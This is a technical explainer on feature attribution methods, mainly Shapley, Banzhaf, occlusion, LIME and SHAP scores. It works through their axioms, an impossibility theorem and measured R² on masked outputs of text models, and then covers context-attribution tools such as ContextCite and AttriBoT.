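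Without efficiency, the other three axioms allow many solutions. Covert and colleagues point out that occlusion scores and Banzhaf values also satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) note that symmetry and dummy are conditional guarantees. Symmetry applies only if a model has two interchangeable features, and dummy applies only if a feature has no effect. A trained neural network will rarely have either kind of feature exactly. Efficiency constrains the scores for every model and input, so the case for Shapley values over the alternatives depends mostly on efficiency.

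Banzhaf values satisfy a different version of it, which Covert and colleagues trace to Nowak (1997). Suppose someone merges features i and j, so that every mask keeps both or hides both. The 2-efficiency axiom is then

score of the merged feature = score of i + score of j

The image model from the previous section outputs 1 only if all three of its patches are present. Each patch has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3. If a user merges two of the patches, the model has two features and outputs 1 only if both are present. The merged patch has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which is the sum of the two original values. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the original Shapley values summed to 2/3. This difference matters in practice because the division of an image into patches, or of a text into words or sentences, is often arbitrary.

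### Efficiency fixes only two masks

If the base is v(nothing), efficiency makes the additive summary exact on the empty input and on the full input. It doesn't directly constrain the summary on the other 2^d − 2 masks. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) proved that a weighted regression on masked outputs satisfies efficiency only if the weights on the empty and full inputs are infinite.

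Very different models can therefore have the same Shapley values. Each of the four models below has three interchangeable patches and outputs 0 for the empty image and 1 for the full one. Symmetry and efficiency alone then give every patch a score of 1/3.

| Model | Outputs with 0, 1, 2 and 3 patches kept | R² of the Shapley summary on all 8 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1/3 for each patch | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 1 |
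| Needs at least two patches | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| Needs any one patch | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 |
| Needs all three patches | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.90 |

The scores satisfy every axiom in all four rows, but their predictions range from perfect to worse than guessing the mean. A reader who sees only three scores of 1/3 can't tell which row applies.

Naudot and colleagues give a more extreme case, a three-feature model that outputs 0 for the empty and full inputs and 1 for everything in between. They show that its Banzhaf values are all 0. Its Shapley values are also 0, because the three features are interchangeable and must share a total of 0. Yet hiding any one feature from the full input raises the output from 0 to 1. None of the four axioms requires the sign of a feature's score to show whether hiding that feature from the full input raises or lowers the output. The sign of an occlusion score does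 show this, by definition, and here occlusion scores each feature at −1.

### One model, three sets of scores

The model that needs all three patches makes it easy to compare the axioms with the masked-output test. Naudot and colleagues use the same outputs to show that occlusion violates efficiency. Occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf all satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity here, so the table lists only the two versions of efficiency.

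| Scores | Score per patch | Base | Efficiency | 2-efficiency | Prediction for the full image | R² on all 8 masks | R² with the best base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | −2 | no | no | 1 | −7 | −24/7 ≈ −3.43 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 0 | yes | no | 1 | −19/21 ≈ −0.90 | 8/21 ≈ 0.38 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | −1/4 | no | yes | 1/2 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |

The last column uses the same scores but sets the base to the value that minimizes squared error. For Shapley values that base is −3/8, which raises R² from −0.90 to 0.38, close to the maximum of 0.43. Most of their poor fit therefore came from the base rather than the scores.

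An identity for the mean squared error under equal weights explains this:

mean squared error = smallest possible error + ¼ × sum of (score of i − Banzhaf value of i)² + (mean of g − mean of v)²

The Banzhaf summary has the smallest possible error. The middle term measures how far the scores are from the Banzhaf values, and the last term measures how far the average prediction is from the average output.

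To derive the identity, call the Banzhaf summary b and split the error g − v into (g − b) + (b − v). As in the derivation of Banzhaf values, b − v adds up to zero over all masks, and also over the masks that keep any given feature. Since g − b is a constant plus a fixed number for each kept feature, the product of the two parts averages to zero. The average squared error is therefore the average of (b − v)² plus the average of (g − b)². The first average is the smallest possible error. The second is the variance of g − b plus the square of its average. Each feature's number is present in half the masks, independently of the others, so it adds a quarter of its square to the variance. The sum of these contributions is the middle term. Because b and v have the same average, the square of the average of g − b is the last term.

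In the three-patch example, the Shapley summary has a mean squared error of 40/192, of which 12/192 is unavoidable, 1/192 comes from the scores, and 27/192 comes from the error in the mean. Occlusion's error is 168/192, made up of the same unavoidable 12/192, 81/192 from the scores, and 75/192 from the error in the mean. A better base would remove only the error in the mean, so occlusion's R² would still be far below zero.

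The same split shows when requiring efficiency adds a lot of error. If a summary matches the model on the empty and full inputs, its average prediction is midway between those two outputs. The last term is large when the model's average masked output is far from that midpoint. Here the midpoint is 1/2 and the average output is 1/8, because seven of the eight masks give 0. In the "not good" example, the midpoint is −1 and the average is 0, which is why R² fell from 0.5 to 0 when the base changed from 1 to the output with everything hidden.

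A user who wants to predict outputs for half-hidden inputs can therefore keep the Shapley values and refit the base. The scores still satisfy efficiency because they add up to v(N) − v(nothing), but the summary is no longer exact for the full image or the empty one. With a base of −3/8, it predicts 5/8 for the full image and −3/8 for the empty one.

Banzhaf values have the opposite weakness, an error of 1/2 on the actual image. A summary that satisfies efficiency, with v(nothing) as its base, cannot make this error. The error grows as the model needs more features. If the model needed ten patches instead of three, each patch would have a Banzhaf value of about 0.002, and the summary would predict about 0.01 for the full image. That is still the best additive fit when all masks count equally, because the model outputs 0 on 1,023 of the 1,024 masks, but it is useless to a person who wants to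 know why the model output 1 for this image.

### The axioms as a choice of weights

Tsai and colleagues connect the axioms to the regression by working out which regression weights make the scores satisfy which axioms. Additivity holds for any fixed set of weights. Symmetry holds if and only if a mask's weight depends only on how many features it keeps. If all weights are finite, adding the dummy axiom leaves only a two-parameter family of weights. Adding 2-efficiency to these three axioms leaves equal weights, which give Banzhaf values, while adding efficiency instead leads to the Shapley weights.

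LIME's exponential weights generally fall outside that two-number family. Suppose an image has three patches and the model outputs 1 whenever the first two are present, so the third has no effect. A regression on all eight masks, with the default weights of LIME's image software and no penalty, gives the third patch a score of about 0.008. This violation is small compared with the scores of about 0.77 for the other two patches, but it means that a small non-zero LIME score doesn't prove that the model uses a feature.

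### The case for axioms

Covert and colleagues argue that Shapley values explain a model more completely than the other methods they compare, mainly because under efficiency the scores divide the model's output among the features. If a model puts a patient's risk at 0.7, and at 0.2 with every feature hidden, the Shapley values add up to the difference of 0.5. Banzhaf values don't satisfy efficiency, so they can't be read as shares of the output.

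They also object that occlusion neglects interactions. In the model that needs only one of three patches, hiding any single patch changes nothing, so occlusion gives all three a score of 0, although together they are responsible for the entire output. (Covert and colleagues warn of the same problem with groups of correlated features.) Shapley values give each patch 1/3. They qualify their preference, however, writing that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use.

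Sarpong and Commey defend axioms as a tool for comparing methods in general. A statement such as "Shapley values satisfy efficiency" is a theorem that holds for every model and dataset, whereas an R² covers only the inputs, removal rule and mask distribution in the test. They also argue that when two methods disagree, usually neither can be called correct until the user has chosen between their axioms. Stating the axioms lets the user decide explicitly what the scores should mean, rather than continue to argue over experiments.

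This helps someone who must choose a method before seeing the model. A bank that has to explain thousands of loan decisions may prefer scores that always add up over scores that predict masked outputs better on average. Additivity is also useful in practice. A tree ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so software can explain each tree separately and add up the results. According to Sarpong and Commey, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for such models in time proportional to the number of trees.

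An axiom is either satisfied or violated, so checking it doesn't measure the size of an error. Banzhaf values violate efficiency whether their total is wrong by 1% or by 98%. Estimates may also violate axioms that the exact values satisfy. Kernel SHAP enforces efficiency even with a small sample of masks, but sampling noise can still give a non-zero score to a feature that has no effect.

### Are these the right axioms for features?

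Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether rules for dividing winnings among players are suitable for dividing credit among features. They first criticize additivity, arguing that the sum of two games means little in most settings. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

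Kumar and colleagues show what the additivity axiom does by removing it. The remaining axioms would allow a division that gives zero to features with no effect and splits the total equally among the rest. On a linear model, this division would absurdly give features with effects of 100 and 1 the same score, 50.5. Additivity rules it out. Kumar and colleagues then argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative on some non-linear models. Their example is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. When hidden features are averaged over, the expected output is zero unless every feature is present, so each feature gets the same share of the output whatever its value.

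Suppose the three features are 10, 1 and 0.1. Their product is 1, and each feature scores 1/3, as in the three-patch example. But raising the last feature by 1 would raise the output by 10, while raising the first by 1 would raise it by only 0.1.

The equal scores describe masking correctly, because hiding any of the three features has the same effect. Any method that satisfies symmetry must therefore score them equally, as Banzhaf values and occlusion also do. Dropping additivity would not help. The example shows that scores for hiding features are a poor guide to the effect of changing them.

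The same confusion can mislead people who want a better outcome. Kumar and colleagues take a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 in the population with a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, the highest possible. The average output is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's output, but they may take the positive value to mean that raising x further would help.

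Another objection is that Shapley values depend on which features are listed. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if features A and B are both present, so that each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Then a third feature, C, is added to the data, and it is always identical to B. If the removal rule fills in hidden features with values that fit the visible ones, keeping C has the same effect as keeping B. The Shapley value of A rises to 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The model behaves the same on real data, but the information shared by B and C now gets 1/3 in total instead of 1/2. Kumar and colleagues point out that two audits of the same model for discrimination could disagree because only one of them listed a duplicate of a sensitive feature.

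Banzhaf values partly solve this problem. They give B and C 1/4 each, so the pair keeps its original total of 1/2, as 2-efficiency guarantees. But A's score still changes from 1/2 to 3/4.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people read the scores correctly. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. A study by Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. Satisfying the axioms can't prevent these problems, because the axioms set conditions on the scores and not on how people understand them.

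Sarpong and Commey reply that such failures follow from specific modelling choices, especially the choice of value function, and that researchers should report those choices. This is a fair reply to the duplicate-feature example, where a different removal rule or feature list changes the scores for a known reason. It is weaker for the multiplication example, where a user who knew every choice would still have three equal scores and no indication of which feature to change.

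### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) formalized this last problem as a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who wants to know how a model f responds when one feature j of an input x changes by at most δ. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. The user must choose between two candidate descriptions of the output over that range, g₀ and g₁, using only the attribution scores.

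The theorem applies to any method that has two properties:

- It is complete: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average of f over a baseline distribution of inputs. This is efficiency with that average as v(nothing).
- It is linear: if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, then each feature's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model. Despite the name, this differs from the additivity axiom, which covers the sum of any two models.

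SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients. There are also two assumptions about the data and the models:

- Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains the whole range from x_j − δ to x_j + δ. The baseline distribution gives a positive probability to the part of that interval outside the range.
- Consider the inputs whose value of feature j lies within δ of x_j. For both g₀ and g₁, the class of possible models includes every function that follows the candidate answer on those inputs, whatever the other features are, and that is piecewise linear with two pieces everywhere else.

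Bilodeau and colleagues note that reasonably sized neural networks with the common ReLU activation can represent such functions when the candidate answers are piecewise linear.

Under these conditions, every rule for choosing between g₀ and g₁ from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping g₀ across all models that follow g₀ near x. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly choosing g₁ across models that follow g₁. No rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than a coin toss, which achieves 1/2 for both.

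The proof constructs models that depend only on feature j. For such a model, completeness and linearity imply that j's score equals f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model far from x can move that average to any value without changing how the model behaves near x, so models with opposite behaviour near x can have identical scores.

Suppose x = 0, the range is ±0.2 and the baseline is fixed at 1. Within the range, one model's output rises with slope 1 and another's falls with slope −1. From the top of the range, both outputs change linearly to −5 at the baseline. Both models output 0 at x, so the feature's score is 0 − (−5) = 5 in both cases, and the applicant can't tell from it whether to increase or decrease the feature.

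A masked-output test can't distinguish the two models either. Both output 0 when the feature is kept and −5 when it is hidden. A base of −5 and a score of 5 predict these outputs perfectly, so R² is 1 for both models. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion scores and Banzhaf values, because they aren't complete in general. But they give the same score as Shapley values when only one feature matters, so they can't distinguish these two models either. Dropping the efficiency axiom doesn't help, because the problem comes from hiding a feature by moving it to a distant baseline.

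### How far the theorem reaches

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity doesn't make an attribution method's scores informative about small changes. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but that is a different kind of result, and Shapley values do satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to their description. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. The proof assumes only that many different models fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon property), and a version in the proof-checking language Lean confirms it.

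Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to the worst case over a rich class of models. They acknowledge that some restriction of this kind is necessary, since most attribution methods correctly describe a linear model. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously. They say that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has no nearby values. For text, the user may want to know exactly what happens when a word is hidden.

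Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs on average in ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 inputs per network. To find the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the scores could be used to predict if raising the feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it.

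SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost all the datasets. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but all the methods were close to chance on images. LIME's success on tabular tasks is weak evidence about its masked version, because Bilodeau and colleagues fitted it to small random changes around the input. These results suggest that the theorem matters for more than contrived models, at least for this kind of question.

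*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributions for groups of features, shows that single-feature scores fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It argues that this is more surprising than Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result, which concerns complex functions. It also criticises them for giving no clear suggestions on what to do instead.

One suggestion is to run the model on the changes that matter. For example, a user might want to know whether a 5% change in ten pixels that may contain a watermark can alter the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A loan applicant who wants to know the effect of one specific pay rise needs only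 one extra run.

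## How well do LIME, SHAP and occlusion predict masked outputs of real models?

We can calculate R² by hand for a toy model with three patches, but we have to measure it for a trained model, because neither the axioms nor the regression weights determine how much the model's features interact.

A method can get a low R² for three reasons:

- The model is not additive, so even the best base and scores predict its outputs poorly.
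- The method weights masks differently from the test, so its scores fit other masks than the ones the tester draws.
- The method used too few masks, so its scores contain sampling noise.

Banzhaf values help to show whether poor predictions come from a non-additive model, the method's weighting of masks, or too few masks. They are the best additive fit when all masks count equally, so if they are estimated from enough masks, their R² in a coin-toss test measures how close the model is to additive. If another method does worse on the same test even with exact scores, the cause is its weighting. If its R² rises with more model runs, it had too few masks. The weighting matters only if the model is not additive, because occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf scores are identical for an additive model.

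### R² on film reviews and reading questions

Kang and colleagues ran the test on three tasks:

- Sentiment has 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, and each word is a feature. The model is DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and the output is the logit of the positive class.
- HotpotQA has 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each sentence of the articles is a feature.
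- DROP has 100 questions that require adding, counting or sorting facts in a passage. Each word of the passage is a feature.

For HotpotQA and DROP, the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers, and the output is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens.

For each input, every method could use the same number of masks to compute its scores, from about 16,000 for the shortest inputs to 43,000 for the longest. The test then used 10,000 random masks per input. LIME was a lasso regression that gave more weight to masks close to the full input, SHAP was Kernel SHAP, and the Banzhaf values came from a ridge regression on masks that kept each feature with probability one half. Kang and colleagues did not test occlusion.

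The table shows the average R² in each length group. The last two columns are for methods that also score groups of features. Faith-Banzhaf adds a score for every pair of features to the Banzhaf regression, and SPEX searches for the few groups that matter most. A dash means there were too many pairs to compute.

| Task | Number of features | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
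| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| | 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 | – | 0.87 |
| | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – | 0.82 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – | 0.76 |
| | 512–1,013 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −4.78 | – | 0.73 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
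| | 64–127 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | – | 0.51 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | – | 0.67 |
| | 256–511 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 | – | 0.48 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| | 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – | 0.63 |

The Banzhaf column shows the most variation in the model's output that additive scores can explain. This is 84% for short reviews, 59% for the longest reviews, and less than half for eight of the nine question-answering groups.

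Nearly all of the shortfall in R² comes from interactions, not from too few masks. When a regression fits d scores to m random masks, noise in the scores lowers R² by roughly (d/m) × (1 − R²). For a 1,500-word review and 43,000 masks, that is about 0.035 × 0.41, or 0.014, so unlimited masks would raise the R² of 0.59 only to about 0.60. The pair scores confirm the role of interactions on short inputs, where they raise R² from 0.84 to 0.96 on Sentiment, from 0.29 to 0.53 on DROP and from 0.38 to 0.63 on HotpotQA.

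LIME scores within 0.02 of the Banzhaf values in every group but one, where it scores 0.10 lower. Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis suggests that the two should match if nearly all the sampled masks hide about half of the features. LIME's low scores on DROP and HotpotQA are therefore mostly due to the model, and no additive method could have done much better on this test.

DistilBERT and a 3-billion-parameter Llama are small by 2026 standards, so these figures may not hold for the largest current models.

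### Why SHAP's R² is negative

SHAP has a negative R² in 11 of the 17 groups. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, because Shapley values are designed to add up to the full output, not to be faithful. This is correct, but it doesn't show whether the error in the summary comes from sampling noise, the scores or the base.

Shapley values can predict masked outputs poorly even with little or no sampling noise. A HotpotQA input with 14 sentences has 16,384 masks, fewer than the 21,504 that each method could use at that length, so the Shapley values for the shortest inputs must have been exact or nearly exact. Their average R² on those inputs is still −1.09.

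This leaves the Shapley weighting, which can affect both the scores and the base. Because the summary must match the full and the empty output, it is wrong by about the same amount on almost every test mask if the model's average output on half-hidden inputs is far from the midpoint between the two. (This assumes Kernel SHAP's usual base, the output with everything hidden. Kang and colleagues' description of the method doesn't specify one.)

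Three pieces of evidence suggest that the base does most of the damage.

Shapley and Banzhaf scores differ only if a model has interactions among three or more features. On the shortest reviews, these interactions account for only 4 of the 16 percentage points that the Banzhaf summary misses, and interactions between pairs account for the other 12. Even so, SHAP's R² is 0.22 lower than the Banzhaf summary's.

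The gap also grows with length in the way that an error in the base would. Suppose that each of d words contributes equally to the difference T between the full and the empty output. With coin-toss masks, the standard deviation of the output is T/(2√d), which shrinks as the text gets longer because the effects of the hidden words average out. A constant error of c × T in the predictions then lowers R² by

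(cT)² / (T²/4d) = 4dc²

If the average output is 7% of T away from the midpoint, c is 0.07. The expected loss is then about 0.2 for 12 words, 0.9 for 48, 3.8 for 192 and 7.5 for 384. The measured gaps between Banzhaf and SHAP for the groups around those lengths were 0.22, 0.93, 4.57 and 7.39. If the scores were off by a fixed percentage instead, the loss would be the same at every length.

This calculation is rough, since real words don't contribute equally. For the two longest groups it predicts losses of about 15 and 29, while the measured losses are 5.4 and 17.9. But it shows how an error that is small compared with the effect of the whole text can produce a very poor R².

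The short HotpotQA inputs resemble the earlier image model that needs all three patches, because at most three sentences contain the information for each answer, as Kang and colleagues note. In the three-patch model, the Banzhaf summary has an R² of 0.43 and the Shapley summary −0.90, and adding irrelevant patches changes neither number. The values measured on the short HotpotQA inputs are 0.38 and −1.09. In the three-patch model, 27/28 of the Shapley summary's extra error comes from the base.

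Faith-Shap, which extends Shapley values to groups, must also be exact on the full and empty inputs. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, Faith-Shap with pairs has an R² of −19.14, against 0.63 for Faith-Banzhaf with pairs. Both fit the same kind of summary to the same model but weight the masks differently, so these results too suggest that the weighting contributes to the poor predictions.

Sampling noise may add to the error on long texts. For a text of 1,500 words, 43,000 masks amount to fewer than 30 per score, and Kernel SHAP mostly samples inputs with almost none or almost all of their words masked, which are less informative about the half-masked inputs in the test. Medians would also have been more informative than averages, because R² has no lower limit and one bad input can outweigh the other 19 in its group. On reviews of 16 to 31 words, the Shapley-Taylor index, another method that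 scores groups of words, has an average R² of 0.46 with pairs but −710.85 with triples.

Keeping the SHAP scores and refitting the base would be a direct check. If R² then rises to near the Banzhaf level, the scores were already good. If it stays low, the scores are wrong, because of either the weights or sampling noise.

### How few masks are enough?

Tens of thousands of model runs per input are practical in a research experiment, but not for a user who wants to know which sentences led to an answer. In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed that a few dozen runs can be enough with ContextCite, a lasso regression that predicts the logit of the answer's probability from random masks that keep each sentence with probability 1/2.

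They compared it with four other ways of scoring sentences:

- occlusion
- the average attention weight on the sentence, attention weights being the numbers that control how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next computation
- the size of the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the sentence's tokens
- the similarity between the sentence and the answer, according to a separate model

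The main comparison used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and questions about whole Wikipedia articles from TyDi QA. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods on both the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between summed scores and the model's real outputs, and the fall in log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. Using up to 256 masks improved it further. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite.

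Occlusion has a lower rank correlation than ContextCite because the two methods fit different masks. Occlusion uses only masks that hide at most one sentence, while the test masks hide about half of the sentences. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, because occlusion uses no random masks. Occlusion also used more model runs than ContextCite on long inputs, with an average of 167 runs for TyDi QA articles, which average 166 sentences. The model's interactions can't explain the gap by themselves, because ContextCite's scores are additive too.

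Thirty-two masks can be enough for 98 sentences because few of the sentences are relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement in the answer by at least a factor of two, and they usually found only a handful. When a lasso is fit to independent coin-toss masks, the number of masks needed is known to grow with k × log(d), where k is the number of relevant sentences and d the total. Doubling the length of an article with irrelevant text therefore adds little to the number of masks needed.

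They also ran Kernel SHAP with the same model runs. Removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest consistently lowered the answer's probability more than removing those SHAP ranked highest, and the gap was especially large with few masks. The part of the gap that disappears with more masks is due to sampling noise in SHAP, and any part that persists is due to the weighting. This comparison uses only the ranking of the sentences, so it isn't affected by the base that probably ruined SHAP's R² in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

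For the same reason, ContextCite's high rank correlations on HotpotQA are compatible with an R² of about 0.4 to 0.5 for additive scores on the same dataset. In the three-patch model, occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf scores all have a rank correlation of about 0.61 with the real outputs, although their R² ranges from −7 to 0.43. The two HotpotQA experiments also used different models and removal rules.

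ContextCite's rank correlations were lower when each feature was a word than when each was a sentence, although it still matched or beat the other methods on DROP. Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. An answer may depend on many individual words, so that 32 masks are too few, or words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, so that no additive summary fits well. Kang and colleagues' results support the second explanation, because their additive scores had an R² of only 0.29 to 0.48 on DROP even with more than 20,000 masks.

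*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that scores new inputs without masking them. A transformer language model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and some track relevant text better than others. AT2 learns one coefficient per head, chosen so that the resulting scores, when added up, correlate with the model's real outputs on random masks. Training takes about 64,000 model runs (32 masks for each of 2,000 examples), but AT2 can then score a new input in less than half the time of a single run.

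On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite-style regressions fitted separately to each input with many masks. It also worked on a reasoning model, a version of Qwen-7B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, tracing the final answer to sentences in the model's written reasoning. AT2 reduces the computation needed for sampling, but its scores are still additive, so they can't express interactions.

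### More precise Shapley values

Most recent work on sampling error aims at estimating Shapley or Banzhaf values more precisely. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, analyse an estimator that uses every model run for every feature's score. For Shapley values, they prove that its variance is at most of the order of

M² × log(d) / m

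where M is the largest absolute output, d the number of features and m the number of masks. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs, while the number of features has little effect on the precision of a single score. For R² the length matters more, because the squared errors of all d scores add up.

The bound depends on the size of the outputs, not on how much they vary. If a model outputs values between 100 and 101, most of the noise comes from the 100, which carries no information about the features. To reduce this noise, Thies and colleagues first fit a set of decision trees to the masked outputs and compute the trees' Shapley values exactly, then use the estimator only on the differences between the model and the trees. By the additivity axiom, the two sets of scores sum to the Shapley values of the model. Across 32 tabular datasets, this correction reliably improved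 the scores of single features but often made the scores of larger groups worse.

They measure success by distance to the exact Shapley values. Removing all sampling noise would give the exact Shapley summary. On the short HotpotQA inputs, a summary that was already exact or nearly exact had a negative R².

### Occlusion and duplicated evidence

Occlusion has a weakness on text, because documents often state the same fact more than once. Suppose two sentences in an article both say that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model gives this date if at least one of them is present. Let the output be 1 if the model gives the date and 0 otherwise. Hiding either sentence alone changes nothing, because the other is still there, so each gets an occlusion score of 0, although hiding both would remove the answer.

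| Copies kept | Real output | Occlusion predicts | Shapley predicts | Banzhaf predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| R² on all four masks | | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf scores are 0.5 for each sentence because both methods also count masks in which the other copy is already hidden. Occlusion uses no such masks. Its summary is exact on the three masks it does use, and more precise measurement would not change its scores.

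Occlusion can also rank sentences badly. If a third sentence raises the output by 0.1 on its own, occlusion ranks it first, with a score of 0.1 against 0 for each copy. That is the right choice if a user may remove only one sentence. If the user may remove two, the top two by occlusion are the minor sentence and one copy, and removing them lowers the output by 0.1, whereas removing the top two by Banzhaf score, which are both copies, lowers it by 1. Occlusion can therefore be unbeatable at removing a single sentence, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, and still do worse than a regression when the test removes three or five.

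The second copy need not be in the article. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a sentence that supports the answer can still get a low score if the model already learned the fact in training. The model's own earlier words can also act as a copy. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement follows from the first. Their method keeps the earlier part of the answer in place while it scores a later part, so hiding the birth date in the source may have no effect on the stated age. Masking the article hides neither kind of copy, so Shapley and Banzhaf scores will also fail to identify the source.

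Duplicates also limit additive summaries in general. If k sentences repeat a fact and any one of them is enough, an additive summary can reach an R² of at most k/(2^k − 1), which is 0.67 for two copies, 0.43 for three and 0.16 for five. Occlusion's low R² with two copies therefore comes mostly from its weighting. With five, the main cause is that the model isn't additive, so changing the method would help little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect their linear fit to break down when many sources contain the same information, and they advise users to check its predictions on a few held-out masks before trusting the scores.

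In newer measurements, occlusion also does worse than methods that hide several features at once. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) audits four decision models with LIME, Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP for log-odds, and occlusion. The first three consistently had higher comprehensiveness, lower sufficiency and a smaller area under the deletion curve than occlusion, all of which count as better. LIME and Kernel SHAP were close to each other, with areas under the deletion curve of 0.194 and 0.211 in one comparison. These measures depend only on which features a method ranks highest, so they are evidence against occlusion but don't show whether SHAP's scores would add up to the right outputs.

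### Faster occlusion scores

Occlusion scores are easy to interpret, but computing them takes one model run per sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts:

- Text before the hidden sentence is the same in every run, so the software can store the model's internal results for it. This saves about half of the computation in theory, and made the process 1.6 times as fast in practice.
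- The software can hide whole paragraphs first and score individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter.
- A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the large one. On HotpotQA, the occlusion scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter version. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88.
- The small model can also select the most promising sentences for the large model to score.

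Together these can make the computation more than 300 times as fast. Liu and colleagues tested the resulting method on three question-answering datasets by checking whether it ranked the sentences with unusually high exact occlusion scores first. It was as accurate as ContextCite on this test and required far less computation.

This comparison measures how closely each method matches occlusion, not how well it predicts the model's outputs on random masks. If an article contains two copies of a fact, occlusion gives each a score of zero because the model can still read the other. ContextCite would be marked down for giving both a positive score, even though its scores predict the effect of hiding both much better.

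One of their checks does test additivity. The summed occlusion scores of a paragraph's sentences correlated at 0.97 with the effect of hiding the whole paragraph, so duplicates and other interactions seem to be rare within a single HotpotQA paragraph. But the questions require facts from different articles, so the important interactions are likely to be between paragraphs, which this check doesn't cover. The check also keeps the rest of the text in place, whereas a coin-toss mask hides half of it.

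Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, went further and removed the dependence on length. In their method, each piece of the prompt has a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully hidden), which the software applies through the model's attention. An occlusion score requires the output when one weight is 1 and the others are 0. They approximate this output with a Taylor series around the full prompt:

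1. A single backward pass gives the first-order term for every piece at once.
2. The higher-order terms would be too expensive to compute separately, so the method differentiates the gradient along random directions and averages the results.
3. For the few pieces whose estimates are the most uncertain, it runs the model with that piece hidden.

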